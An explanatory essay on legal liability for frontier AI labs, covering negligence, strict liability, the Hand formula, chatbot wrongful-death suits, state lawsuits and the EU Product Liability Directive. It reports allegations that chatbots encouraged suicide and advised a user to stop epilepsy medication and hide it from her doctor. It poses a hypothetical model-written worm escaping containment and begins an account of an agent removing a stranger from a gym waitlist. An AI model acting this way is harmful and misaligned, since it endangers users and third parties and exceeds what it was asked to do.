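# Legal liability and the incentives of frontier AI labs

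## How liability gives a company a reason to take care

Legal liability is the obligation to pay for harm to somebody else. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes an accident, liability determines whether the injured person or the company that built the system bears the loss. It also gives the company a reason to prevent accidents, since a company that expects to pay for harm will spend something to avoid it. The strength of that reason depends on whether the company must pay for all the harm its systems cause or only for harm it caused by carelessness. Lawyers and economists disagree about which rule suits frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among them), and some would rather rely on standards and regulation than on lawsuits. The disagreement draws on law much older than computers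 and on an economic theory of accidents that scholars developed mostly in the 1970s.

### Torts and negligence

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim money. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists at least three purposes of tort law: compensating people for wrongful injuries, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. Arguments about frontier labs are mostly about deterrence. One reason, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that preventing harm plausibly matters more than fairness between the two parties to a lawsuit when the risks are as large as a biological catastrophe. In the United States, judges built most of tort law case by case. It is largely state law, so a lab faces fifty related bodies of law.

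The most common tort is negligence, in which a defendant is liable only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff (the person who sues) must ordinarily prove duty, breach, causation and damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) illustrates these elements with a hypothetical case. Researchers testing a new model's capabilities at a lab prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the lab's containment, spreads to millions of machines and does a great deal of damage. The owner of some of the ruined machines sues.

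She must first show that the lab owed her a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid causing people like her this kind of harm. For injury to people and damage to property, the lab owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. The duty is much narrower for lost revenue and other purely financial losses. Second, she must show breach, meaning that the lab's containment fell short of reasonable care. A court would consider expert opinion and what other labs do, and it would treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence against the lab. Third, she must show that the breach caused the damage. This requires that the damage would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the lab could reasonably have anticipated the result. Fourth, she must show damage of a kind that the law recognises,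 which includes ruined machines. If she proves all four, the lab owes her compensatory damages equal to her loss. For especially bad conduct, a court may add punitive damages to punish or deter.

### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability, a company is liable for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The owner of the ruined machines would still have to prove her damage and trace it to the lab, but the quality of the containment would no longer matter. American courts apply this rule sparingly. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics, describes negligence as the dominant form of liability, with strict liability kept mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. The legal term is "abnormally dangerous activity", meaning one that carries grave risk even when people conduct it carefully. Courts also weigh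 how common an activity is and how much good it does when deciding whether it qualifies.

Product liability, the liability of a product's makers and sellers for harm caused by its defects, is only partly strict, though it is often described as a second area of strict liability. In the mid-1960s the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes summaries of the law for judges to use, endorsed a rule that made sellers liable for unreasonably dangerous defects even if they had "exercised all possible care", and most states adopted it. In 1998 the institute published a replacement, which it describes as having three categories of defect with a separate legal standard for each. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law-school casebook, reproduces the text.

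A manufacturing defect exists when a product departs from its intended design. Liability for such a defect is strict, meaning that the maker is liable even if it took care, but the plaintiff must identify the departure. In a Texas case, the owner of a Ford pickup blamed a crash on a rear axle that had come loose. The jury found for him, but the state's supreme court ordered a new trial in 2007 because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications.

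A product has a design defect when every unit is made as designed but the design itself is at fault. Under the 1998 text, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Similarly, a product has a warning defect when the seller left out reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

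The last two definitions both depend on the word "reasonable". To decide whether an alternative design was reasonable, a court compares what it would have cost with the danger it would have removed, which is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, first told his readers that strict liability covered design defects. He published a correction in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) after noticing that the 1998 text had moved design defects to a test more like negligence. But the institute's text is guidance, not legislation, and states vary. Some courts ask instead whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which can be harder on the maker. Van der Merwe and colleagues call product liability a mix of standards, which seems the safest description.

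The distinction could matter a good deal for AI. Copies of a model are normally identical, so a complaint about how the model behaves will tend to look like a complaint about design or warnings, where the law is closest to negligence. A plaintiff might try to argue that a model that acts against its developer's written specification has departed from its intended design. All of this assumes that a court would treat a model as a product, which is not settled.

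### Paying for other people's losses

The economic case for liability starts from the observation that a company takes too little care when it does not pay for harm to others. Harvard's *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, a teaching essay, illustrates this with a chimney. Sparks have a 1% chance of setting the householder's roof on fire, and a fire would cost him $10,000, so his expected loss (the chance multiplied by the cost) is $100. A device that catches the sparks costs $80, so he buys it without a law requiring him to.

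If the wind instead blows the sparks onto his neighbour's roof, the device still costs $80 and still prevents $100 of expected loss, but the householder will not buy it unless he has to pay for the damage. Liability makes the $100 his own expected loss again, which gives him a reason to buy the device. It does not make him buy every possible precaution, and economists do not think it should. If the device cost $200, he would do better to go without it and pay for the occasional fire, and so would the two households taken together. The aim is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions, even if that means accepting some accidents that could have been prevented.

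A negligence court has to make this comparison itself, because it must decide whether the defendant should have bought the device. The best-known statement of how to do so comes from Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* In January 1944 a barge, the Anna C, broke loose from a pier in Manhattan and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed her. Two tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody noticed the leak. She sank with her cargo of flour. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether her owner had been careless in leaving her unattended. He said that it depended on the probability of her breaking away (P), the loss if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Care is due when

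B < P × L

that is, when the precaution costs less than the expected loss that it prevents. Hand put no figures to the letters. He pointed to the short January days and the wartime bustle of the harbour, and held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss. In its original setting, then, the formula helped a judge to organise his reasons. He did not calculate anything with it.

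Courts can misuse the formula by judging in hindsight. Once the neighbour's house has burned down at a cost of $10,000, a precaution costing $9,999 may look worthwhile, although the expected loss was only $100. Courts can also err by lumping precautions together. In a variant of the chimney example, one coat of fireproof paint costs $30 and cuts the expected loss from $100 to $10, while a second coat costs another $30 and removes the last $10. Together the coats cost $60 and save $100, so both may seem justified, but the second costs $20 more than it saves. A court should therefore consider each further precaution separately. For a frontier lab, the question would be whether the particular test or safeguard it left out was worth having, given everything else it had already done.

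### Care and activity

If courts apply the formula correctly, negligence and strict liability produce the same precautions, a result that Shavell credits to work by Brown in 1973. When a company spends x on care, an accident causing harm h has probability p(x), so the total expected cost to everyone is x + p(x)h. This total is smallest at some level of spending, x*. Under strict liability the company pays the whole sum, so it minimizes its own costs by spending x*. Under negligence the court sets the required level at x*. A company that spends less is liable for the harm and faces an expected cost of at least x* + p(x*)h, which is more than the x* it would cost to comply. Spending more than x* gains it nothing, so it again chooses x*.

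*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) separates the care people take from their activity level, meaning how much of the risky activity they do, and shows that the two rules affect activity level differently. Even a careful driver occasionally hits a pedestrian, and the more he drives, the more often it happens. Under negligence, he owes nothing as long as he drives with due care, so he considers only what a trip is worth to him and will take it even if the expected harm to pedestrians is greater. Under strict liability, he pays for the pedestrians he injures however careful he was, so he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the harm he can expect to cause.

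For businesses, the same effect works through prices. Under a negligence rule, a taxi firm that takes due care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so its fares leave out that harm and passengers take too many rides. Strict liability raises the fare by the expected harm to pedestrians, and demand falls. In the notation above, each extra ride costs the firm x* under negligence and x* + p(x*)h under strict liability. The choice of rule matters more when the difference, p(x*)h, is larger, meaning that more expected harm remains after all worthwhile precautions. This partly explains why courts reserve strict liability for activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous even when done carefully.

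In negligence cases, courts rarely ask whether a defendant should have driven less, mainly because they cannot tell how much driving would have been right. Shavell notes that negligence has the same weakness for any precaution a court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks his mirror. How hard a frontier lab's staff think about what could go wrong may be another such precaution, if the lab's safety depends partly on it. Strict liability encourages that effort without a court having to measure it.

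Shavell's argument needs two qualifications. First, it applies most directly to harm to strangers. Customers who know the risk of food poisoning take it into account when deciding how often to eat out, so even a negligence rule leads them to eat out the right amount. If they underestimate the risk, they eat out too often. Users of an AI model are customers of a sort, though it is doubtful how well they can judge its risks, while people harmed by a model they have never used are strangers. Second, victims may influence accidents too. Under strict liability, careful pedestrians can count on compensation, so they may walk too much. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm leads both sides to the right level of activity, so the better rule depends on whose activity it is more important to restrain.

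### A worked example

Suppose a frontier lab is about to release a model that has a 5% chance of causing $100m of harm to strangers. A $2m test would let the lab find and fix some of the problems, cutting the chance to 1% and the expected harm from $5m to $1m. Under the Hand formula, the lab should run the test because it costs less than the $4m of expected harm it would prevent.

| | With the test | Without the test |
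|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | $2m | $0 |
| Expected harm to strangers | $1m | $5m |
| Lab's expected cost under negligence | $2m | $5m |
| Lab's expected cost under strict liability | $3m | $5m |

Under negligence, a lab that runs the test has taken reasonable care and owes nothing if the harm happens anyway, so its whole cost is the $2m test. A lab that skips the test is careless and must pay for any harm, at an expected cost of $5m. Under strict liability, the lab pays for the harm whether or not it ran the test. Its expected cost is $3m with the test ($2m for the test plus $1m in damages) and $5m without it. Both rules therefore give the lab a reason to run the test, but the remaining $1m of expected harm falls on the lab under strict liability and on the strangers under negligence.

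The liability rule can also determine whether the lab releases the model. Suppose the model would earn the lab $2.5m before any of these costs. Under negligence, the lab runs the test, releases the model and makes a profit of $0.5m. Under strict liability, releasing the model would lose the lab $0.5m, so the lab doesn't release it.

Which result is better depends on whether anyone else gains from the release. If nobody does, the release produces $2.5m of value and costs $3m in testing and expected harm. Society is $0.5m worse off with it, so strict liability gives the better result. But suppose the release also brings $1m of gains to people who do not pay the lab for them, perhaps because others build on its research. The release is then worth $3.5m against the same $3m, so negligence gives the better result, and strict liability blocks a release that would leave society $0.5m better off.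 Economists call such gains external benefits, and they are central to the argument against strict liability for AI.

The two rules lead to different decisions only when a model would earn the lab between $2m and $3m. Above that range the lab releases the model under both rules, and below it the lab releases the model under neither. The width of the range equals the $1m of harm that the test cannot remove. If frontier models carry large risks that no known precaution removes, the range is wide. If good testing removes nearly all the danger, the two rules lead to almost the same decisions.

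Negligence could also close the gap if courts treated the release itself as a question of care. The example treats it as a matter of activity, which a negligence court does not judge. Ramakrishnan disputes that this is the natural way to see it, arguing that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can equally count as a lack of care, and that courts can and sometimes do find a breach in the decision to go ahead at all. Under the Hand formula, the burden of holding the model back is the $0.5m of profit that the lab forgoes, and the expected harm avoided is $1m, so the release is negligent. If the $1m of outside gains is included, the burden rises to $1.5m and the release is reasonable. A court that could make this calculation would get the right answer in both cases, which neither simple rule does. But it would need to know what the lab stood to earn, how much risk remained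 and what the model was worth to everyone else, and the need for such information has made courts reluctant to judge activity levels.

### What the example assumes

The arithmetic holds only if courts judge care correctly, victims sue, the company can pay and plaintiffs can prove causation. The dispute over AI liability is largely about where these assumptions fail, and which rule loses more of its effect when they do.

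Under strict liability, a court needs to establish only who caused the harm and how large it was. Under negligence, it must also work out what care was worth taking and what care the lab took. If it wrongly decides that a reasonable lab could skip the $2m test, a lab under negligence will skip it, and expected harm will stay at $5m. Courts can also require too much care. Suppose a second test costs $0.8m and cuts the chance of harm from 1% to 0.5%, which reduces expected harm by only $0.5m. If courts insist on this wasteful test, the lab will run it, because $2.8m for both tests is less than $2m for the first test plus $1m in expected damages. The model that earns $2.5m will then no longer reach the public even under negligence. The choice between the two rules therefore depends in large part on how well judges and juries can assess the testing of frontier models, and there are few decided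 cases to go by.

Victims may not sue, because it costs too much or because they never learn what happened. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the case of someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of an AI system and who has no idea that AI was involved. Unclaimed losses weaken both rules, but not equally. Suppose that victims claim only 45% of their losses. Under negligence, skipping the test costs the lab $2.25m in expected damages and running it costs $2m, so it still runs the test. Under strict liability skipping costs the same $2.25m, but running the test costs $2.45m, because the lab goes on paying for some of the remaining harm. It skips. Negligence does better here because taking care wipes out the lab's liability, where under strict liability care only reduces it. (A company too poor to pay in full has similarly weakened incentives.)

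That advantage could easily disappear. The Harvard essay points out that negligence suits are more expensive to bring, since the plaintiff has to prove a breach, and that fewer victims may sue. If victims claimed 60% of losses under strict liability and 35% under negligence, the result would reverse, and only the lab under strict liability would run the test. The example also leaves out the cost of the lawsuits. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. He sees no clear reason to expect either rule to be cheaper overall, because strict liability brings more suits and negligence brings more expensive ones.

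Causation is a problem under both rules, since strict liability only relieves the plaintiff of proving carelessness. She has to connect her loss to a particular model, and others may stand between her and the developer, including a company that adapted the model, a company that built a service on it, and the user who gave it instructions. Under negligence, she must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented her loss. In the example it probably would have, because the test prevents four out of five accidents. A test that prevented only one in five might still be worth its cost, but a plaintiff who had to show that it would more likely than not have prevented her loss would lose her case.

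## What AI developers can be sued for today

An injured person in the United States can already sue an AI developer for negligence. California's civil code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care, other states have similar rules, and companies that train models have no general exemption. It is less clear whether plaintiffs can also sue for product liability and which defences developers can raise. Lawyers are arguing these questions mostly in suits by families whose relatives died after long conversations with chatbots. By December 2026, none of the best-known suits had ended with a developer being found liable, so the case law consists largely of early rulings on what plaintiffs may argue.

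### The Garcia order

The fullest of these rulings is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional or famous characters. Sewell Setzer III joined it at 14 and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders before they started the company and later rehired them.

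The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before either side had presented evidence. A judge deciding such a request must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and ask only whether they would support a claim. The order Conway signed on 20 May 2025 therefore contains no finding about what the app did to Sewell.

In the order, Conway treated Character.AI as a product only "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", and not where they arise from ideas or expressions within it. On this view, the lack of an age check can be a defect, as can a design that makes chatbots stammer and appear to type like people, but a chatbot's remark about suicide cannot. Conway did not decide whether a language model sold on its own is a product, though she let Garcia treat one as a component of the app. Some lawyers have described the order more broadly. In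 the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's side described the core issue as whether the language model behind the chatbots is a defective product. The title of a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, is broader still.

She took the distinction from earlier cases, including a Florida ruling against the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose app had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit the plaintiff. The judge in that case treated the app as a product because the plaintiff blamed its design, not any idea it conveyed. Treating an app as a product helps a plaintiff more in Florida than in many other states, because Florida's supreme court has adopted the American Law Institute's older rule on defective products, which is stricter than the 1998 text.

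Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He would not treat software or online services as products at all. Conway's reasoning gives him some support, since she wrote that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, which ties the defects to the content. An age check is easy enough to separate from what a chatbot says, but a model's tendency to agree with its user is much harder to separate because it results from training and appears only in what the model says. The distinction may hold up better for AI agents that send commands to other computers, where the harm does not depend on persuading anybody.

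The defendants argued that they were not liable for negligence because they owed Sewell no duty of care. In Florida, people ordinarily have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that nobody had taken custody of Sewell. Conway relied instead on a general rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take care to reduce it. She found that releasing the app was enough to create this duty, given the allegation that the defendants knew of its dangers. She also let claims for failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment proceed, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

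Conway's treatment of Google matters most to frontier labs, because many of them supply models to other companies. Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model, contributed technology to the app and supplied computing services that the app needed to run. Conway held that this could make Google liable as the maker of a component, or for aiding and abetting Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Google would not have been liable merely because Character Technologies used similar technology that Google had made public. Goldman worries that any developer that lets others build on its model could now be strictly liable for what they build. The order does not go that far, since Conway stressed how closely Google was allegedly involved. But his worry has some basis, because under the Florida rule she cited, a component maker can also be liable without such involvement if the component itself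 is defective and causes the harm.

### Settlement and bankruptcy

No appeals court reviewed the order in *Garcia* before the case ended. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case along with other families' suits. Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) lists Colorado, Florida, Texas and New York among the states involved, and dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) counts five cases. A settlement is not a finding of liability, and a trial judge's order does not bind other judges. Lawyers can still cite *Garcia* as an example of how one judge reasoned, which is useful because there are so few examples.

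Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. In its court papers, the company put its assets and its liabilities at between $50m and $100m each and said it hoped to resolve all the legal claims against it together, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits and makes the people who brought them wait with other creditors, although states can usually still enforce their laws.

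Lawsuits alone don't explain Character.ai's bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive blaming legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Mint also reports that the company was losing $8m to $9m a month, largely on computing power and staff, so it would have struggled even without the lawsuits.

### Suits by families against OpenAI

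OpenAI faces a larger group of claims. Matt and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him instructions, as The San Francisco Standard's *Family blames Sam Altman, ChatGPT for teen son's suicide* (2025) reports. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to launch before a Google announcement. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT directs people to crisis helplines and that it would keep improving its safeguards.

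The Raines are suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, and one of their arguments could support either of the last two claims. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material, and chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. If so, the Raines have an example of an alternative design, and under the Hand formula the burden of adopting it may have been small. OpenAI could answer that, unlike refusing to print song lyrics, cutting off a person in distress can be dangerous. The burden would then include harm to other users, which is harder for a jury to assess than engineering costs.

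Around the start of February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to bring the Raines' suit and others from several counties before one judge. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases, while the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Murphy also paused the cases until they had a trial judge. He decided that they share enough questions to be heard together. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, although the proceeding's official name is the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

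A newer suit shows how hard it can be to prove causation even with a complete record of what the chatbot wrote. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy and died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 27 October. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision but then drew up a plan for stopping her medication over about 25 days, advised her to hide the change from her doctor and dismissed symptoms that may have been seizures. OpenAI called the circumstances heartbreaking and said that newer models were better at recognising emergencies.

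The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. A test found little of the drug in her body, about a fifth of the minimum therapeutic level according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026). These findings don't establish who is responsible. People with epilepsy sometimes die this way even while taking their medication. Her parents will have to show that she would probably have lived if the chatbot had behaved as they say it should have, which requires evidence about both the drug and what she would have done without the chatbot's advice.

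### Suits by states

State governments can avoid some of these difficulties because consumer-protection laws let them seek penalties for deceiving the public without having to prove what caused a particular death. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman, on 1 June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* describes an 83-page complaint with ten counts, including negligence, strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety). OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

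Florida is asking for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. In a comparable suit by New Mexico against Meta, the jury found 75,000 violations, which came to $375m at that state's maximum of $5,000 each. At Florida's maximum, the same number would come to $750m. Such penalties could give a lab a strong reason to be careful about what it tells the public. They are less suited to making it take the right amount of care with the product, because they depend on the number of violations rather than the harm.

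On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the trial. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the order would require OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, warn users of its risks at each login and stop developing new models without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. The last demand would give a state judge a role close to that of a national regulator, in a lawsuit largely about children and chatbots. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when confident of its safeguards, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by December.

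*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. The states accuse the company of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) reports that they also want to restrict work on models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. No court has tested these allegations either.

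### What a developer can say in its defence

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US federal law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Someone defamed by a stranger on a social network can therefore sue the stranger but usually not the network. The immunity does not cover content that the company helped to create. Because a chatbot composes its answers, its developer seems closer to an author than to a host.

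The developer can reply that the model only recombines what other people wrote, at a user's request. This argument is most plausible when a chatbot repeats a web page it has just retrieved, and least plausible when it writes a medication plan for one person. Conway did not rule on section 230, and the question still seems to need a ruling from an appeal court.

Free speech is the more developed defence. The First Amendment limits courts as well as legislatures, so a developer can argue that damages would punish speech or deprive users of it. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she declined to hold "at this stage" that the chatbots' output was speech, because the defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining how similar they were. She drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing only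 for herself, asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI system decides what to remove from a website.

Several commentators think that Conway was wrong. A commentary from AEI, the American Enterprise Institute, argues that a chatbot's output communicates ideas and uses characters and dialogue, which are the reasons the Supreme Court gave for treating video games as speech. Goldman says that words strung together are speech by definition and that the only real question is who is speaking. He seems right that a court will find it hard to deny that ordinary sentences are speech, but the developer could still lose, because American law already imposes liability for some speech, including fraud and defamation. The same defence is at issue in a suit by a widow who says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. Law360's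 *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeal court refused to hold a publisher liable after two people relied on its encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms and became gravely ill from eating them. The court held that product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be similar. A chatbot that discusses the history of epilepsy treatment resembles the encyclopedia, while one that calculates tomorrow's dose for a particular patient is more like the chart.

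Developers also try to limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use offered its services "as is" and capped what it would owe a user at the greater of $100 or the user's payments over the previous year. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and pointed out that its terms forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent. Such terms have limited force in a case about death or injury. A minor can usually cancel a contract, as Garcia did on her son's behalf, and California courts generally refuse to enforce a waiver of liability for gross negligence. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 text, the seller of a new product cannot use a disclaimer to defeat a valid claim for personal injury, which is one practical reason for plaintiffs to argue that a model is a product. A user also cannot waive the rights of strangers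 by agreeing to the terms. Contracts matter more between companies, where a lab and a deployer can agree in advance which of them will bear a loss.

A warning can help a developer where a waiver would not. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be inaccurate and had not believed the story, and because the host had not shown that OpenAI was careless. Warnings may help developers less when users trust a chatbot over their doctors.

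### Losses that are only financial

The economic-loss rule, which is not specific to AI, also protects developers. Under this rule, a plaintiff can seldom recover in negligence for a purely financial loss, meaning one that does not result from injury to her or damage to her property. California's supreme court applied it in 2019 after a gas leak drove thousands of people near Los Angeles from their homes. Local businesses lost customers for months, but they could not claim their lost profits in negligence because the gas had not damaged their property. Courts justify the rule mainly on the ground that liability would otherwise have no obvious limit. If the businesses could recover, their suppliers might be able to as well, and then the suppliers' own suppliers.

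This gap could be large for frontier labs, because an AI system could do much of its harm through computer networks, and the rule excludes a lot of the resulting losses. In the example of the escaped worm, the owner of the ruined machines can sue. But if a thousand shops can't take payments for a week because the worm disabled somebody else's servers, the shops usually can't sue. If the ruined machines are worth $10m and the shops lose $90m, the lab has to account for only a tenth of the expected harm when it decides how much to spend on containment. Making the developer strictly liable would not automatically close the gap, because product liability has a similar rule. There are exceptions, for instance where the defendant had a special relationship with the plaintiff, and courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property.

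### Autonomy and a proposed federal law

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A lab therefore cannot claim that its model's autonomous actions broke the causal link between the lab and the injury.

A lab can no longer defend itself by arguing that the model acted by itself, but this does not make the lab strictly liable. The plaintiff must still prove her case, and the lab can still argue that somebody else was at fault or that no reasonable developer would have expected the model to do what it did. The distinction between autonomy and unforeseeability may matter a good deal. As models take more actions that nobody specifically asked for, defendants will probably try to present the first as the second.

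Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would settle nationwide whether AI systems are products by defining them as such, and would let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court. Plaintiffs could sue over defective design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise, and could bring a strict liability claim for a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. A design claim would normally require proof of a reasonable alternative, as under the American Law Institute's 1998 text, so this part of the bill is closer to negligence than one might expect of a product liability law. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive liability. It will lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Legislators elsewhere have proposed either going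 further towards strict liability or shielding developers from it.

### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product. This includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet without holding a copy, but not free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Models placed on the market by that date stay under the old rules, but labs replace their leading models so often that this will soon matter little.

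Liability is strict, but the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how the product might be used and how any ability to keep learning after release affects it.

Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter in chatbot cases. They can also recover for damage to property, unless they used it only for work, and for the loss or corruption of data, unless they used the data even partly for work. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. If the worm destroyed a business's servers, the business would have to rely on national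 law.

Several provisions make it easier to prove a case against a company that holds most of the evidence. Once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. If the technology is so complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving defect or causation, she need only show that it is likely, and the company must then disprove it. American plaintiffs can also demand documents from the other side, often more of them, but they have no general presumption of this kind.

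The manufacturer also has defences. It can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, unless the defect came from its own update or from its failure to supply an update that safety required. It can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, though a member state may remove this defence, within limits. Where it remains, the directive is less strict than it first appears for the risks that trouble people most about frontier models, which are those nobody yet knows how to test for. The manufacturer is also not liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service, which could protect a lab whose model escaped during internal testing.

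The directive does not entirely remove the problem that troubled Conway, because its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who had a toxic reaction after following advice in an Austrian newspaper column. The column said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the author meant minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer might argue that a chatbot's bad advice does not make the chatbot defective either. The claimant would reply that the software itself malfunctioned when it produced the advice. The claimant's argument seems stronger, but no court has ruled on it yet.

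Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. Germany's government, for instance, approved a bill in December 2025 and sent it to parliament. If a state is late, an injured person cannot sue a company directly under the directive, because a directive binds only states. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and the European Commission can take the state to court.

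The Commission had meant to pair the directive with an AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, which would have helped people who sue for carelessness under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it, and it did so later that year. People who lose money or a job through a developer's carelessness, but suffer no injury or property damage, can therefore rely only on their own country's law.

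## Why the rule matters even when the harm is small

The families suing OpenAI lost relatives. Most mistakes by AI systems do far less harm, and the people affected seldom sue. The rule on who pays may matter in these cases too, partly because they are likely to come first and there may be so many of them. A gym booking in Australia is an example of a low-stakes incident, in which an AI system does something it should not but causes little loss.

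### The gym booking

On 10 August 2026 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that an AI agent had removed a stranger from the waitlist for a gym class. An agent is an AI system that acts through other software, for instance by making bookings. The user of this agent, whom the ABC called Andrew, works for a company that sells AI products. He was experimenting with OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks, and had connected it to Anthropic's model Claude.

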